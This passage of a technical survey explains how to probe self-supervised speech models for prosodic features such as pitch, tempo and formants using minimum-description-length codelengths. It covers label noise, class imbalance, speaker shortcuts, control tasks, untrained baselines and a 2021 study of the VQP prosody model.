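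De Jong and Wempe compared the resulting rates with hand counts for 50 recordings. The correlation was 0.71 for stretches of at least five seconds and 0.88 for whole recordings. The script mostly missed unstressed syllables. *Comparing manual and automated methods for calculating speaking rate in Parkinsons disease* (2025) found only moderate agreement between the script and hand counts, which was best when researchers tuned the settings to each speaker.

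Word-level tempo labels are much noisier than utterance-level ones, even though the formula is the same. At four syllables per second, five seconds of speech contain 20 syllables, so missing one lowers the measured rate by 5 per cent, while missing one in a two-syllable word halves it.

With a transcript, researchers can look up the syllables in a dictionary, but they then have to decide which syllables to count. In *Articulation rates' inter-correlations and discriminating powers in an English speech corpus*, Plug, Lennon and Gold compare five rate measures, including canonical rates, based on the dictionary form, and surface rates, based on what the speaker pronounced. "Probably" has three canonical syllables, but many people say it with two. If the word lasts 400 milliseconds, its rate is 7.5 syllables per second by the first count and 5 by the second, enough to change its label from fast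 to slow.

Rhythm has no such formula. Julião, Abad and Moniz (2022) stress in *A Simple Feature Method for Prosody Rhythm Comparison* that rhythm is not the same as rate. Speakers in their data took between 0.9 and 1.71 seconds to say "Please call Stella", but the distances between the stressed syllables stayed in roughly the same proportions. A probe's good score on intensity or syllable counts is therefore only indirect evidence that the model encodes rhythm.

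### Formants

Formant trackers usually use linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the spectrum of a short window as a small set of resonance peaks. The user sets the number of peaks and the maximum frequency. Praat's manual page *Sound* recommends five formants below a ceiling of 5,000 hertz for an average man, 5,500 for an average woman and 8,000 for a young child. If the ceiling is too high, too few peaks are left for the low frequencies, and a vowel with formants at 300 and 600 hertz may appear to have a single formant near 500. According to Praat's *FAQ*, this happens mainly when the user applies the women's setting to men's back vowels, such as the one in "too". Using a single ceiling for a mixed corpus therefore produces errors that depend on the speaker's sex and the vowel.

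LPC also fits peaks to sounds that have no clear formants. In the hiss of an "s", it still returns an F1, which reflects the shape of the noise. If a researcher averages F1 over all the frames of a word, words with many hissing sounds can get unusual values, and a probe can predict the label by detecting those sounds. Computing the labels only from voiced vowels fixes this, and a sharp drop in the score after that change indicates that the probe was relying on the hissing sounds.

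Formant labels also contain some pitch information. A voice has energy only at multiples of F0, and the tracker has to infer the resonance from these harmonics, so it tends to place the formant too close to the strongest one. Shadle, Nam and Whalen (2016), in *Comparing measurement errors for formants in synthetic and natural vowels*, tested this on synthetic vowels with known F1. Most methods, including the one in Praat, made large errors toward the strongest harmonic, and so did four experienced phoneticians working by hand. In natural speech, the bias affected every automatic method. An earlier experiment that they review kept the formants constant while F0 fell from 120 to about 75 hertz, but the LPC estimates of F1 varied by 22 to 78 hertz. A probe could therefore predict an F1 label slightly better than chance from pitch alone.

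### Frames, words and utterances

The label and the representation have to cover the same stretch of audio. Frame labels suit pitch, intensity and formants, while a tempo label has to span at least several syllables. Ten minutes of speech gives 30,000 frames, but their labels are far from independent, because neighbouring frames nearly always have the same label and similar vectors. If the researcher shuffles the frames, the probe will have trained on the neighbours of most frames it has to predict, and the code will be shorter than it would be for new speech. Keeping whole recordings together prevents this.

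To label a word or an utterance, the researcher has to pool its frame vectors, usually by averaging them, which can erase a pitch contour. Suppose the pitch of one word rises from 180 to 220 hertz and that of another falls from 220 to 180, so that both average 200. If every frame encoded only its own pitch, the two averaged vectors would be identical, and encoding a "rising" or "falling" label would take a full bit. In practice a Transformer block mixes in information from other frames, so some trace of the direction may survive. If a probe predicts pitch well from single frames but can't tell rises from falls on averaged vectors, this suggests that the pooling lost the direction, not that the layer failed to encode it.

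One remedy is to average the two halves of the word separately and join the results, which doubles the vector from 768 to 1,536 numbers. Julião and colleagues divided each sentence into ten equal parts and kept the peak loudness of each. With these ten peaks, a sentence's nearest neighbour was another reading of the same text 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.0 per cent for six features that summarised the whole sentence. The probe can instead learn how much weight to give each vector, as Voita and Titov's probes did for spans of text. Splitting and weighting both give the probe more to learn, and the codelength includes the bits this takes.

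### Classes and continuous values

Pitch in hertz is continuous, but the standard MDL probe needs classes. Voita and Titov assume that each label is one of *K* classes, and both parts of their online formula depend on this. The uniform code for the first block would be infinitely long if there were infinitely many possible labels. The later blocks need a probability for each label, and a continuous distribution gives any exact pitch a probability of zero.

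The simplest method is to split the values in two at the mean, as Weston and colleagues did, or at the median. A cut at 200 hertz gives words at 201 and 300 hertz the same label and words at 199 and 201 hertz different ones, although the pitch tracker can barely distinguish 199 from 201. Splitting at the median makes the classes equal in size, but splitting at the mean does not if the values are skewed. For example, word durations of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 800 milliseconds have a mean of 300, so only one of the five words counts as long.

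More bins keep more detail. Chiu and colleagues sorted pitch, tempo and energy into three levels, but acknowledge that even three levels may underestimate how much a model encodes, and suggest probes that predict the value itself. Neural pitch trackers use much finer bins, from 200 in Nieradzik's model to 1,440 in another. With so many bins, each has few examples. The code length also doesn't depend on the order of the bins, so a label takes the same number of bits whether the probe put the rest of the probability on the bin next to the correct one or on one an octave away.

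A continuous target needs a probe that predicts a probability density, such as a bell curve with a mean and a width for each word. Alice and Bob also have to agree on a rounding step δ. The probability of a rounded value is roughly the density multiplied by δ, so the label takes

−log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ δ

bits. Suppose pitch varies across a corpus with a standard deviation of 4 semitones (twelfths of an octave), and a probe predicts it with a standard deviation of 2. With rounding to 0.1 semitones, a fixed bell curve for the whole corpus takes 7.37 bits per label and the probe 6.37. With rounding to whole semitones, they take 4.05 and 3.05. The probe saves one bit per label in both cases, but the ratio of the two codelengths rises from 1.16 to 1.33 merely because of the coarser rounding. For continuous targets, the number of bits saved is therefore a better measure than compression.

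A density with heavier tails than a bell curve is also safer, because a few octave errors could otherwise dominate the total code length. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 semitones, a label an octave away from the prediction takes 26 bits more than one that matches it exactly.

| Target | Uniform code, bits per label | What the labels discard |
|---|---|---|
| Split at the mean | 1 | Distance from the mean |
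| Split at the median | 1 | Distance from the median |
| Four equal bins | 2 | Differences within a bin, and the order of the bins |
| Continuous value | None; needs a reference density | Differences smaller than the rounding step |

### Unequal classes shorten the code

If a share *q* of the words is high, the class-prior code takes

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits per label. This binary entropy is 1 when the classes are equal and falls as they become more unequal. With 60 per cent of the words in one class and 40 in the other, it is 0.971. With 70/30 it is 0.881, and with 80/20 it is 0.722.

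When one label is more common, a probe can shorten its code even if the representation is pure noise. It can learn the imbalance by adjusting only its threshold, usually within a few dozen examples, and from then on it can match the class-prior code. Suppose a probe encodes 1,000 labels with a 60/40 split in 950 bits. It saves 50 bits compared with the uniform code, but 29 of them come from the class frequencies, so at most 21 can come from the representation.

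Unequal class sizes distort comparisons between features even more. If word duration splits 80/20 and pitch 50/50, a layer that encodes neither would need about 722 bits for 1,000 duration labels and 1,000 bits for 1,000 pitch labels. A reader who saw only these numbers would wrongly conclude that the layer encodes duration. A median split usually prevents this problem, but not for syllable counts, which are whole numbers. If 60 per cent of the words have one syllable, no threshold can divide the words into equal halves. A study should therefore report each feature's class-prior codelength alongside its uniform codelength.

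### Speaker identity as a shortcut

If one pitch threshold covers both men and women, a probe can do well by recognising the speaker's sex, which is easy to read from speech models. Chiu and colleagues' probes classified sex with at least 99 per cent accuracy at the best layer of every model, and accuracy stayed high at all layers. If nine in ten of each speaker's words fall on one side of the threshold, a probe that only recognises which side that is can reach a compression of 2.1 without following any change in pitch.

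Chiu and colleagues' results may partly reflect this effect, since they set their pitch levels over the whole corpus. They also probed five models built only to recognise speakers, which reached 79 to 86.5 per cent on pitch but only 67.5 to 71.5 per cent on tempo. The gap could mean that the pitch labels partly identify speakers, but these models may also encode pitch itself, and the classes may differ in size.

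The simplest correction is to set the threshold at each speaker's median, so that speaker identity alone doesn't predict the label. Weston and colleagues instead changed the audio, shifting each recording to a median pitch of 150 hertz before it entered their model. Computing the codelength separately for men and women is a quick test for any remaining shortcut. If the compression comes from the difference between the sexes, most of it will disappear within each group.

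The order of the words can also give the probe an advantage. In a random order, nearly every speaker appears in the early blocks, so the probe can learn the characteristics of each voice and use them when the same speaker appears later. The codelength is still valid, but it measures how easily a probe reads pitch from familiar speakers. To test whether the probe generalizes to new speakers, the researcher has to keep all of a speaker's words in one block. Nieradzik grouped recordings by speaker for the same reason when testing pitch trackers.

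If 20 speakers each contribute 50 words and each speaker's words stay in one block, the blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600 words in the earlier example hold 2, 2, 4 and 12 speakers. The first probe then trains on only two voices, so the total code length depends on which two they are. Repeating the calculation with several speaker orders shows how large this effect is. If the code is much longer with separate speakers than with the words in random order, the probe in the random-order test was relying on voices from its training data.

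### Labels from a table of speech sounds

Some labels can be looked up instead of measured. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* probed text models that read words as strings of phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language, and took its labels from the PanPhon database. PanPhon gives each phoneme one of three values for each phonological feature: + if it has the feature, − if it lacks it, and 0 if the feature is irrelevant. The sound "k", for instance, is + for "consonantal", − for "voice" and 0 for "strident". With *K* = 3, the uniform code takes 1.58 bits per label.

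A second set of labels described whole words, to test for vowel harmony, a rule in languages such as Turkish that makes the vowels in a word agree. A word was labeled + if all the relevant sounds were +, − if they were all −, and 0 if it mixed the two, whereas a 0 for a single phoneme meant that the feature was irrelevant. Features that obey harmony compressed poorly in the vectors for single phonemes but well in the encoder's output, which combines information from the whole word.

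Because the classes were unequal, the study gave rare values more weight in the probe's loss. This means the probe is no longer trained to produce the shortest code, because it gives rare labels more probability than their frequency justifies. If the weights also enter the final sum, the result is not a number of bits. But the weighting does keep the probe from gaining an advantage from class frequencies. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, every compression score was below 1.0, whereas an unweighted probe with enough data could have scored above 1.0 just by learning which value was most common.

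A language has only a few dozen phonemes, too few to train a probe. The study therefore trained the text model several times from different random starts, collected the phoneme vectors from every run, and included each vector three times. In an online code, these copies pose a risk similar to that of repeated speakers. If one copy falls in an early block and another in a later one, the probe has already been trained on the same vector and label by the time it reaches the later block.

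The same table could label audio once a forced aligner has located the phonemes. These labels would be free of octave errors and LPC artefacts, but they would describe the dictionary pronunciation, which can differ from the recorded one. For example, English speakers often pronounce a final "d" with little or no vocal fold vibration, but the table would still mark it as voiced.

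## Choosing the probe and its controls

A probe can score well even if the speech model has learned nothing about the feature. If a layer preserves most of the input, a large probe with many labels can learn to compute pitch from it, much as pitch-tracking software does from the waveform. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on random labels, or on the output of an untrained network, and comparing the scores.

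### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang call their random-label test a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb throughout the corpus. They drew common tags more often, which gave the random labels roughly the same class sizes as the real ones. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

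Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it on layer 1 of the text model ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large network was also very good at memorising random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it slightly lowered the large network's selectivity, to 4.1. Smaller hidden layers raised selectivity, as did a suitable amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and, for this task, fewer training examples.

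Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1 and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag.

### Codelengths on the same task

Voita and Titov repeated this experiment with codelengths. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

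| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. That vector is enough to determine the word's random tag, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But the probe had to learn the random tags word by word, so they took 302 kilobits to encode, compared with 173 for the real tags.

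Voita and Titov then tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, all except the two with 50 units. The online code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Its length ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits for the real tags, but from 275 to 438 for the random tags, because smaller probes can memorise less. Since the size of the gap between real and random tags depended heavily on the probe, a study should not present it as a property of the layer alone.

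The variational code showed the same contrast. On layer 1, the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real tags.

Accuracy also varied too much between random seeds to rank layers 1 and 2. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48 per cent on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2. With another, the order reversed, with scores of 97.38 and 97.48. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart over five seeds, and layer 1 had the shorter online code in all ten probe settings, by 19 to 24 kilobits.

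These results are the main evidence for preferring codelength to accuracy, but they come from a text corpus with nearly a million labels in 45 classes, and none of the ten probes was linear. Codelengths could be much less stable for a two-way pitch label on a few thousand words.

### Random labels for speech

Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random tag creates a task unlike real language. In the control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in real language it can be either. The best model for such a task memorises the vocabulary and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model, and it scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones.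 That small gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. If a representation identifies the word, it also contains information about any label that depends only on the word.

A control task is most useful when it matches a shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls with text models. Its probes predict whether an intermediate state will lead the model to the right answer. Because states early in the chain of reasoning are more likely to do this, a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states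 at each position.

A speech study can do the same with speakers:

- Give each speaker one random label. The probe can then succeed only by recognising voices.
- Shuffle the real labels within each speaker. This keeps each speaker's share of high-pitched words but breaks the link between a word's label and its sound. If the code for the real labels is much shorter, the probe must be using something that varies from word to word.

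The number of bits needed to memorise random labels depends on the number of groups. With 20 speakers and two equally likely labels, any code for the first control needs at least 20 bits on average, because the labels are as unpredictable as 20 coin tosses. If the probe quickly learns to tell the voices apart, the labels for 1,000 words may take little more than 20 bits. One random label for each of 400 distinct words would need at least 400 bits on average. A very short code for random speaker labels therefore means that the layer makes voices easy to recognise and that the pitch labels need a separate threshold for each speaker, not that the probe is too large.

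Shuffling all the labels freely is a simpler check. Encoding the shuffled labels should take about as many bits as the class-prior code, or more if the early probes are overconfident. If it takes clearly fewer, the probe has probably trained on labels it was supposed to predict. Peng and Nuchged ran this check on their linear probes and found about 0 bits of usable information.

Randomly shuffling the frame labels cannot show how much a probe gains from neighbouring frames, because it also destroys the similarity between their labels. Shifting each recording's frame labels by a few seconds, with the end wrapping round to the start, preserves long runs of equal labels but breaks their alignment with the sound. If the probe still compresses the shifted labels well, it is probably recognising frames next to the ones it trained on.

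### Untrained networks

Random labels test what the probe can memorise, while an untrained network tests how much of the score comes from the architecture and the input. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, encoding the labels from layer 1 took 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones, compared with 462 from layer 0. The random layers helped because they mixed in information from the surrounding words.

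The trained layers had a shorter online code than their random counterparts in all seven tasks. The one exception with the variational code was in deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where trained layer 2 took 56.8 kilobits and its random counterpart 54.3, although the trained layer gave higher accuracy.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, found a larger exception. They used the online code to probe text models for the gender of the person described in a biography, with a random-weight version of every layer as the baseline. Close to the final layers, the random network compressed the labels noticeably better than the trained one. Only in the last layers did the trained models overtake it again. (The paper's formula divides the online codelength by the uniform one, so lower should be better, but its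 discussion treats higher values as better.)

The evidence on untrained speech networks comes from probes scored by measures other than description length. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) compared trained and random versions of three speech models, using linear classifiers to predict phonemes. Two of the models were recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one audio frame to the next. When the classifier used single frames, one recurrent network scored nearly as well with random weights as with trained ones at every layer. When it used vectors pooled over a whole utterance, the trained network was clearly better. Chrupała and colleagues explain that even a random recurrent layer mixes in nearby frames, which makes phonemes easier to read, while averaging over time brings the random activations close to zero. The third model, a Transformer,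 did not improve with depth when its weights were random, because each of its layers mixes frames from the whole recording.

Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, tested whether HuBERT encodes the puff of air that separates the "p" in "peak" from the one in "speak", and the related difference between "p" and "b". Their linear probes, scored by AUC, were nearly perfect on trained Transformer layers and far worse, though still better than chance, on random ones. Probes on a HuBERT trained only on non-speech sounds were also nearly perfect. Probes did better on the speech-trained model than on the non-speech one only after Martin and colleagues reduced each representation to its 8 or 16 main dimensions.

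The untrained baseline matters even more for pitch. In the experiment by Tanibata and colleagues, networks trained for only 100 steps scored about 0.74 on relative pitch but 0.18 on identifying phonemes. By the end of training, pitch scores had risen to 0.85 to 0.86, and phoneme scores to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. Part of this contrast arises because the chance score is about 0.5 for a balanced two-way label and far lower for 38 phonemes. But even measured from 0.5, the networks had made about two-thirds of their final gain on pitch after 100 steps.

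Researchers have to decide which parts of the network to randomise. Randomising everything shows what training added overall. Randomising only the Transformer blocks and keeping the trained convolutional encoder shows what training added after the encoder. This is the closest equivalent to Voita and Titov's test. Peng and Nuchged drew the random weights with one standard method for two of their models and a different one for the other two, and they warn against comparing the baselines across models. Their random networks typically scored 0.38 to 0.60 on four emotions, where chance is 0.25. For one trained model, the representation passed to its language model scored slightly below the random baseline on two emotion datasets. They therefore base their conclusions on the difference between trained and random networks of the same type.

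A network trained on other sounds is a stricter baseline. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) compared their Dutch models with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech recordings, to test whether a result came from learning speech or from learning to represent sound in general. For pitch and intensity, which also occur in music and animal calls, the non-speech model may well do almost as well as the speech model. The result would still be valid, but it could not support the claim that the model learned the feature from speech.

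### Spectrograms and other simple inputs

A probe can also predict the feature from a simple description of the audio, without a speech model. A mel spectrogram gives each frame's energy in several dozen frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress this into a short description of the spectrum's overall shape. They suit formants, which are peaks in that shape, but lose most of the fine detail that carries pitch. It is therefore easy for a layer to outperform MFCCs on pitch, and a spectrogram is a fairer comparison.

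*Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content* (Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this comparison depends on the probe. The study used a linear probe and a Conformer, a network with about 5 million weights that combines Transformer and convolutional layers, and scored both by F1 or accuracy.

| Task | Spectrogram, linear | HuBERT, linear | Spectrogram, Conformer | HuBERT, Conformer |
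|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase boundaries (F1) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Emphasised words (F1) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Emotion (accuracy) | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

With the linear probe, HuBERT scored much higher than the spectrogram on phrase boundaries. With the Conformer probe, the difference nearly disappeared, because the Conformer can find the boundaries in the spectrogram. Given only pitch, energy and voice activity, the Conformer scored 0.44 on boundaries and the linear probe scored 0.07. On emotion, HuBERT kept a large lead with both probes.

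Wallbridge and colleagues also trained a Masked Prosody Model, which receives only pitch, energy and voice activity and learns to fill in hidden stretches of them. With the Conformer, it scored 0.53 on boundaries and 0.65 on emphasised words, slightly better than HuBERT on both. Without the simple inputs and the small specialised model for comparison, HuBERT's scores on these two tasks would have looked like evidence that it had learned a lot about prosody.

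Comparing codelengths for a spectrogram and a model layer is complicated because the inputs differ in size. A linear two-way probe needs 81 weights for a spectrogram with 80 bands and 769 for a layer with 768 numbers. The smaller probe may learn faster from the first few blocks, which would shorten its code. Researchers can check this by reducing the layer to 80 dimensions, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.

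Suppose that layer A from the earlier example takes 510 bits for 1,000 pitch labels, the same layer with random weights takes 700, and a spectrogram, a standard description of the sound, takes 640. Layer A saves 490 bits compared with the uniform code, but the untrained layer already saves 300 and the spectrogram 360. Training therefore saved 190 bits, and the labels take 130 fewer bits with layer A than with the spectrogram. These smaller figures support a claim about what the model has learned.

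### A linear probe or a small network

A linear probe is the best default. It was the most selective type in Hewitt and Liang's tests, and it does the least computation of its own. It can also compute relative pitch by subtracting the speaker's usual pitch from the word's pitch, provided the layer represents the two along separate directions.

A linear probe can miss information that a layer encodes nonlinearly. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent accuracy, while the simpler bilinear probe reached 89.0. A study can therefore add a small network as a second probe. If the network's code is much shorter than the linear probe's, the layer contains the feature in a form that a linear boundary cannot separate.

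Even a linear probe can memorise a small speech corpus. With 769 weights, it can fit any two-way labelling of up to 769 words if their vectors are in general position. In the 1,000-word example, the last probe trains on 400 words, so it could fit them perfectly even if the labels were random. Without a penalty, training then keeps increasing the weights, and the probe becomes overconfident about the next block. Weight decay prevents this, and small corpora need more of it.

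The best amount of weight decay may differ from layer to layer. One fair solution is to compute the online code with each of eight settings and keep the shortest code. Alice then needs only 3 extra bits to tell Bob which setting she used. The list of settings must be the same for every layer. Researchers should also rescale each layer's representations to the same mean and spread, because the same weight decay affects a layer with large values differently from one with small values. They can calculate the mean and spread from the whole dataset, since Bob already has all the representations.

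### The code, the blocks and the stopping rule

The online code suits most speech studies because it is easier to set up, but it depends on the order of the words and on where the blocks end. The variational code avoids both problems but needs long training: Voita and Titov trained theirs for 200 passes through the data.

Changing the blocks changes the codelength even if nothing else changes. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example merges the second and third blocks, so that the probe trained on 100 words encodes the next 300. If it still uses the same number of bits per label, the total rises from 510 to 550 bits for layer A and from 598 to 634 for layer B. Layer A still has the shorter codelength, by 84 bits instead of 88. But comparing layer A under one schedule with layer B under the other would give a gap of either 124 or 48 bits.

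The stopping rule should use the loss, because a probe can keep the same accuracy while becoming more confident in its mistakes, which lengthens the code. When Voita and Titov adapted an existing set of text tasks, they replaced its F1-based stopping rule with one based on the loss. In their part-of-speech experiments, they stopped training an ordinary probe when the loss on a separate development set had not reached a new low for four consecutive passes. Leaving that set's labels out of the total code length affects all layers equally, but the total is then no longer the full length of the message.

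Training every probe for the same number of passes through its data is a poor choice because the earliest probes, which have the least data, would get the fewest weight updates. With batches of 32 words, one pass through 100 words updates the weights 4 times, and one pass through 400 words updates them 13 times. A layer could then seem to need more data when its probe only needed more updates.

### Random seeds and word orders

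An online codelength for a small corpus varies with the probe's starting weights and, often more strongly, with which words fall in the first blocks. Researchers should therefore repeat it with several seeds and data orders, using the same ones for every layer. Suppose that over ten orders layer A takes between 480 and 560 bits and layer B between 550 and 660. The ranges overlap, but if B's codelength is 70 to 110 bits longer than A's in every order, the ranking is reliable. Comparing the layers within each order reveals this consistency, which separate averages would hide.

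The speech model also has its own random seed. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained two copies of each type of model from different starting weights. Tanibata and colleagues had only one copy of each, and at one checkpoint the best layer led by less than 0.002. They warn against relying on the exact best layer and base their conclusions on groups of layers. Repeating the probe cannot show how results vary between copies trained from different seeds, so a study of one public model can only rank the layers of that model.

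### What to report

A study should report accuracy or AUC beside the codelength when readers need to know how well the probe eventually predicted the labels. A long code can mean that the probe never predicted them well, or that it learned to do so slowly, as with the random tags on ELMo's layer 0. Accuracy on the last block shows which happened. If the classes are unequal in size, AUC, or accuracy together with the share of the largest class, is better than accuracy alone. When AUC is high but the codelength is close to that of the class-prior code, the probe's probabilities may be poor, as in the earlier 51 per cent example, or the probe may have had too few training examples for most of the message. Most speech studies publish only accuracy, F1 or AUC, so a new study also needs one of these scores for comparison.

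A complete report of an MDL probe on speech would include:

- the number of labels, speakers and recordings, the size of each class, and how the researchers set the threshold
- the total codelength in bits, with the uniform and class-prior codelengths for the same labels
- the formula for compression, since some papers invert the ratio
- the type of code, the end of each block, and whether each speaker's words stay together
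- the type and size of the probe, the weight decay, the scaling of the inputs, and how the researchers pooled the frames
- the stopping rule and the labels it used
- the number of seeds and word orders, and the spread of the difference between layers
- the codelengths for shuffled labels, for random labels assigned by speaker, for an untrained network and for a spectrogram, all with the same probe settings
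- the parts of the untrained network that had random weights, and the method of drawing them
- accuracy or AUC on the last block

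## The 2021 study of pitch, rhythm, tempo and formants

Weston and three colleagues at the London company Novoic presented their prosody model at the ICML machine learning conference in 2021. They wanted vectors that keep the prosody of speech but reveal little about the speaker, for uses such as looking for signs of depression or Alzheimer's disease in a patient's voice. They used online codelengths to find out which acoustic features the vectors contained. They also used them to calculate a score, the de-identification ratio, for how well the vectors concealed the speaker.

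### From a recording to one vector per word

The model, VQP (for vector-quantized prosody), works on heavily reduced audio. The researchers prepare each recording in three steps:

1. They measure the median pitch of the voiced parts with Praat and shift the recording so that this median becomes 150 hertz. Typical male voices move up and typical female voices move down.
2. They cut the waveform from 16,000 readings a second to 500.
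3. They rescale it to a standard mean and spread and slice it into "audio-words", each of which holds one word and up to two seconds of the silence before it.

A signal sampled 500 times a second cannot carry frequencies above 250 hertz. A voice with a fundamental of 150 hertz has its second harmonic at 300, so little remains of a typical vowel except a tone that follows its pitch and loudness. F2 and F3 disappear, as does F1 except in vowels where it is very low, such as the one in "see". Pitch is also lost wherever a speaker rises more than about nine semitones above the median.

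A prosody encoder then turns each audio-word into a single vector. It starts with nine convolutional layers, each reaching twice as far back as the one before, which together cover 512 readings, or about one second. For each of 30 filters, the encoder keeps the largest value from anywhere in the word. It transforms these 30 numbers linearly and cuts the result into three slices of ten. A quantizer replaces each slice with the closest of 32 stored vectors, and a final linear step rejoins the slices.

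Picking one of 32 vectors takes 5 bits, so the encoder output carries at most 15 bits per word and has only 32,768 possible values. Weston and colleagues kept the number of bits low to leave no room for fine details that might identify the speaker.

Finally, a Transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector takes a sequence of up to 32 words and adds context to each one. During training, the researchers hid 30 per cent of the words. For each hidden word, the model had to pick the right quantized vector from ten candidates. The nine wrong ones came from other hidden words in the same recording. The training data contained about 7.5 million words of natural speech, including TED talks, television scenes and meetings.

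### Ten features and four other models

The probes had to predict whether each of ten features was above or below its mean. A matching US patent application, *Method for Obtaining De-identified Data Representations of Speech for Speech Analysis* (2023), defines the features more fully than the paper does. The values for pitch, intensity and the formants are medians. Word duration includes the silence before the word, so it partly measures pauses. For example, a 300-millisecond word that follows a 700-millisecond pause has a duration of one second.

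Weston and colleagues ran the same probes on four existing models. Two were wav2vec 2.0 and its predecessor, vq-wav2vec. The third, Mockingjay, is a Transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of a spectrogram. The fourth, TRILL, also takes spectrograms as input, but it is trained to produce similar vectors for sounds that are close together in time. Each table cell gives the AUC on the last block of data, followed by the online codelength in kilobits.

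| Feature | VQP | wav2vec 2.0 | TRILL | Mockingjay | vq-wav2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.742 / 55.78 | 0.546 / 63.88 | 0.558 / 63.65 | 0.558 / 63.62 | 0.569 / 63.49 |
| Intensity | 0.662 / 60.97 | 0.557 / 64.19 | 0.596 / 63.48 | 0.558 / 64.20 | 0.567 / 64.10 |
| Number of syllables | 0.616 / 63.13 | 0.508 / 65.58 | 0.519 / 65.51 | 0.513 / 65.50 | 0.516 / 65.48 |
| Articulation rate | 0.537 / 65.12 | 0.506 / 65.26 | 0.522 / 65.19 | 0.510 / 65.29 | 0.514 / 65.19 |
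| Speech rate | 0.541 / 64.88 | 0.515 / 65.03 | 0.532 / 64.94 | 0.519 / 65.01 | 0.519 / 64.97 |
| Syllable duration | 0.497 / 65.47 | 0.509 / 65.52 | 0.524 / 65.44 | 0.508 / 65.49 | 0.513 / 65.48 |
| Word duration | 0.749 / 54.58 | 0.522 / 65.58 | 0.544 / 65.40 | 0.536 / 65.50 | 0.539 / 65.47 |
| First formant | 0.574 / 65.58 | 0.668 / 62.73 | 0.735 / 58.03 | 0.629 / 64.07 | 0.696 / 61.26 |
| Second formant | 0.514 / 65.60 | 0.643 / 63.11 | 0.743 / 57.43 | 0.586 / 64.87 | 0.666 / 62.95 |
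| Third formant | 0.509 / 65.71 | 0.667 / 62.24 | 0.779 / 54.39 | 0.623 / 63.90 | 0.688 / 61.92 |

Weston and colleagues conclude that the four baselines mainly encode timbre, while VQP "selectively learns non-timbral prosody". The table supports this for some features. VQP has by far the shortest code for pitch and word duration, and clearly the shortest for intensity and syllable count. TRILL has the shortest code for all three formants, and VQP the longest.

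The evidence for tempo is much weaker. VQP's code is shorter than the best baseline's by only 0.07 kilobits on articulation rate and 0.06 on speech rate, or about 0.1%. On syllable duration, VQP's AUC is slightly below chance and TRILL has the shortest code. The only tempo feature that VQP clearly encodes is word duration, which is also the only one that includes the pause.

### What the codelengths imply about the labels

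The main text does not give the number of labels or the size of each class, and refers to the supplementary materials for the distribution of each feature. Both can be estimated from the table, but the estimates that follow are inferences.

Rows that seem to carry no information have codelengths of about 65.5 kilobits. For syllable count and syllable duration, the baselines all lie between 65.44 and 65.58 kilobits, with AUCs of 0.508 to 0.524. A probe that learns nothing about two equally sized classes needs about one bit per label, so each feature probably had about 65,500 labels. A likely exact figure is 65,536, a power of two.

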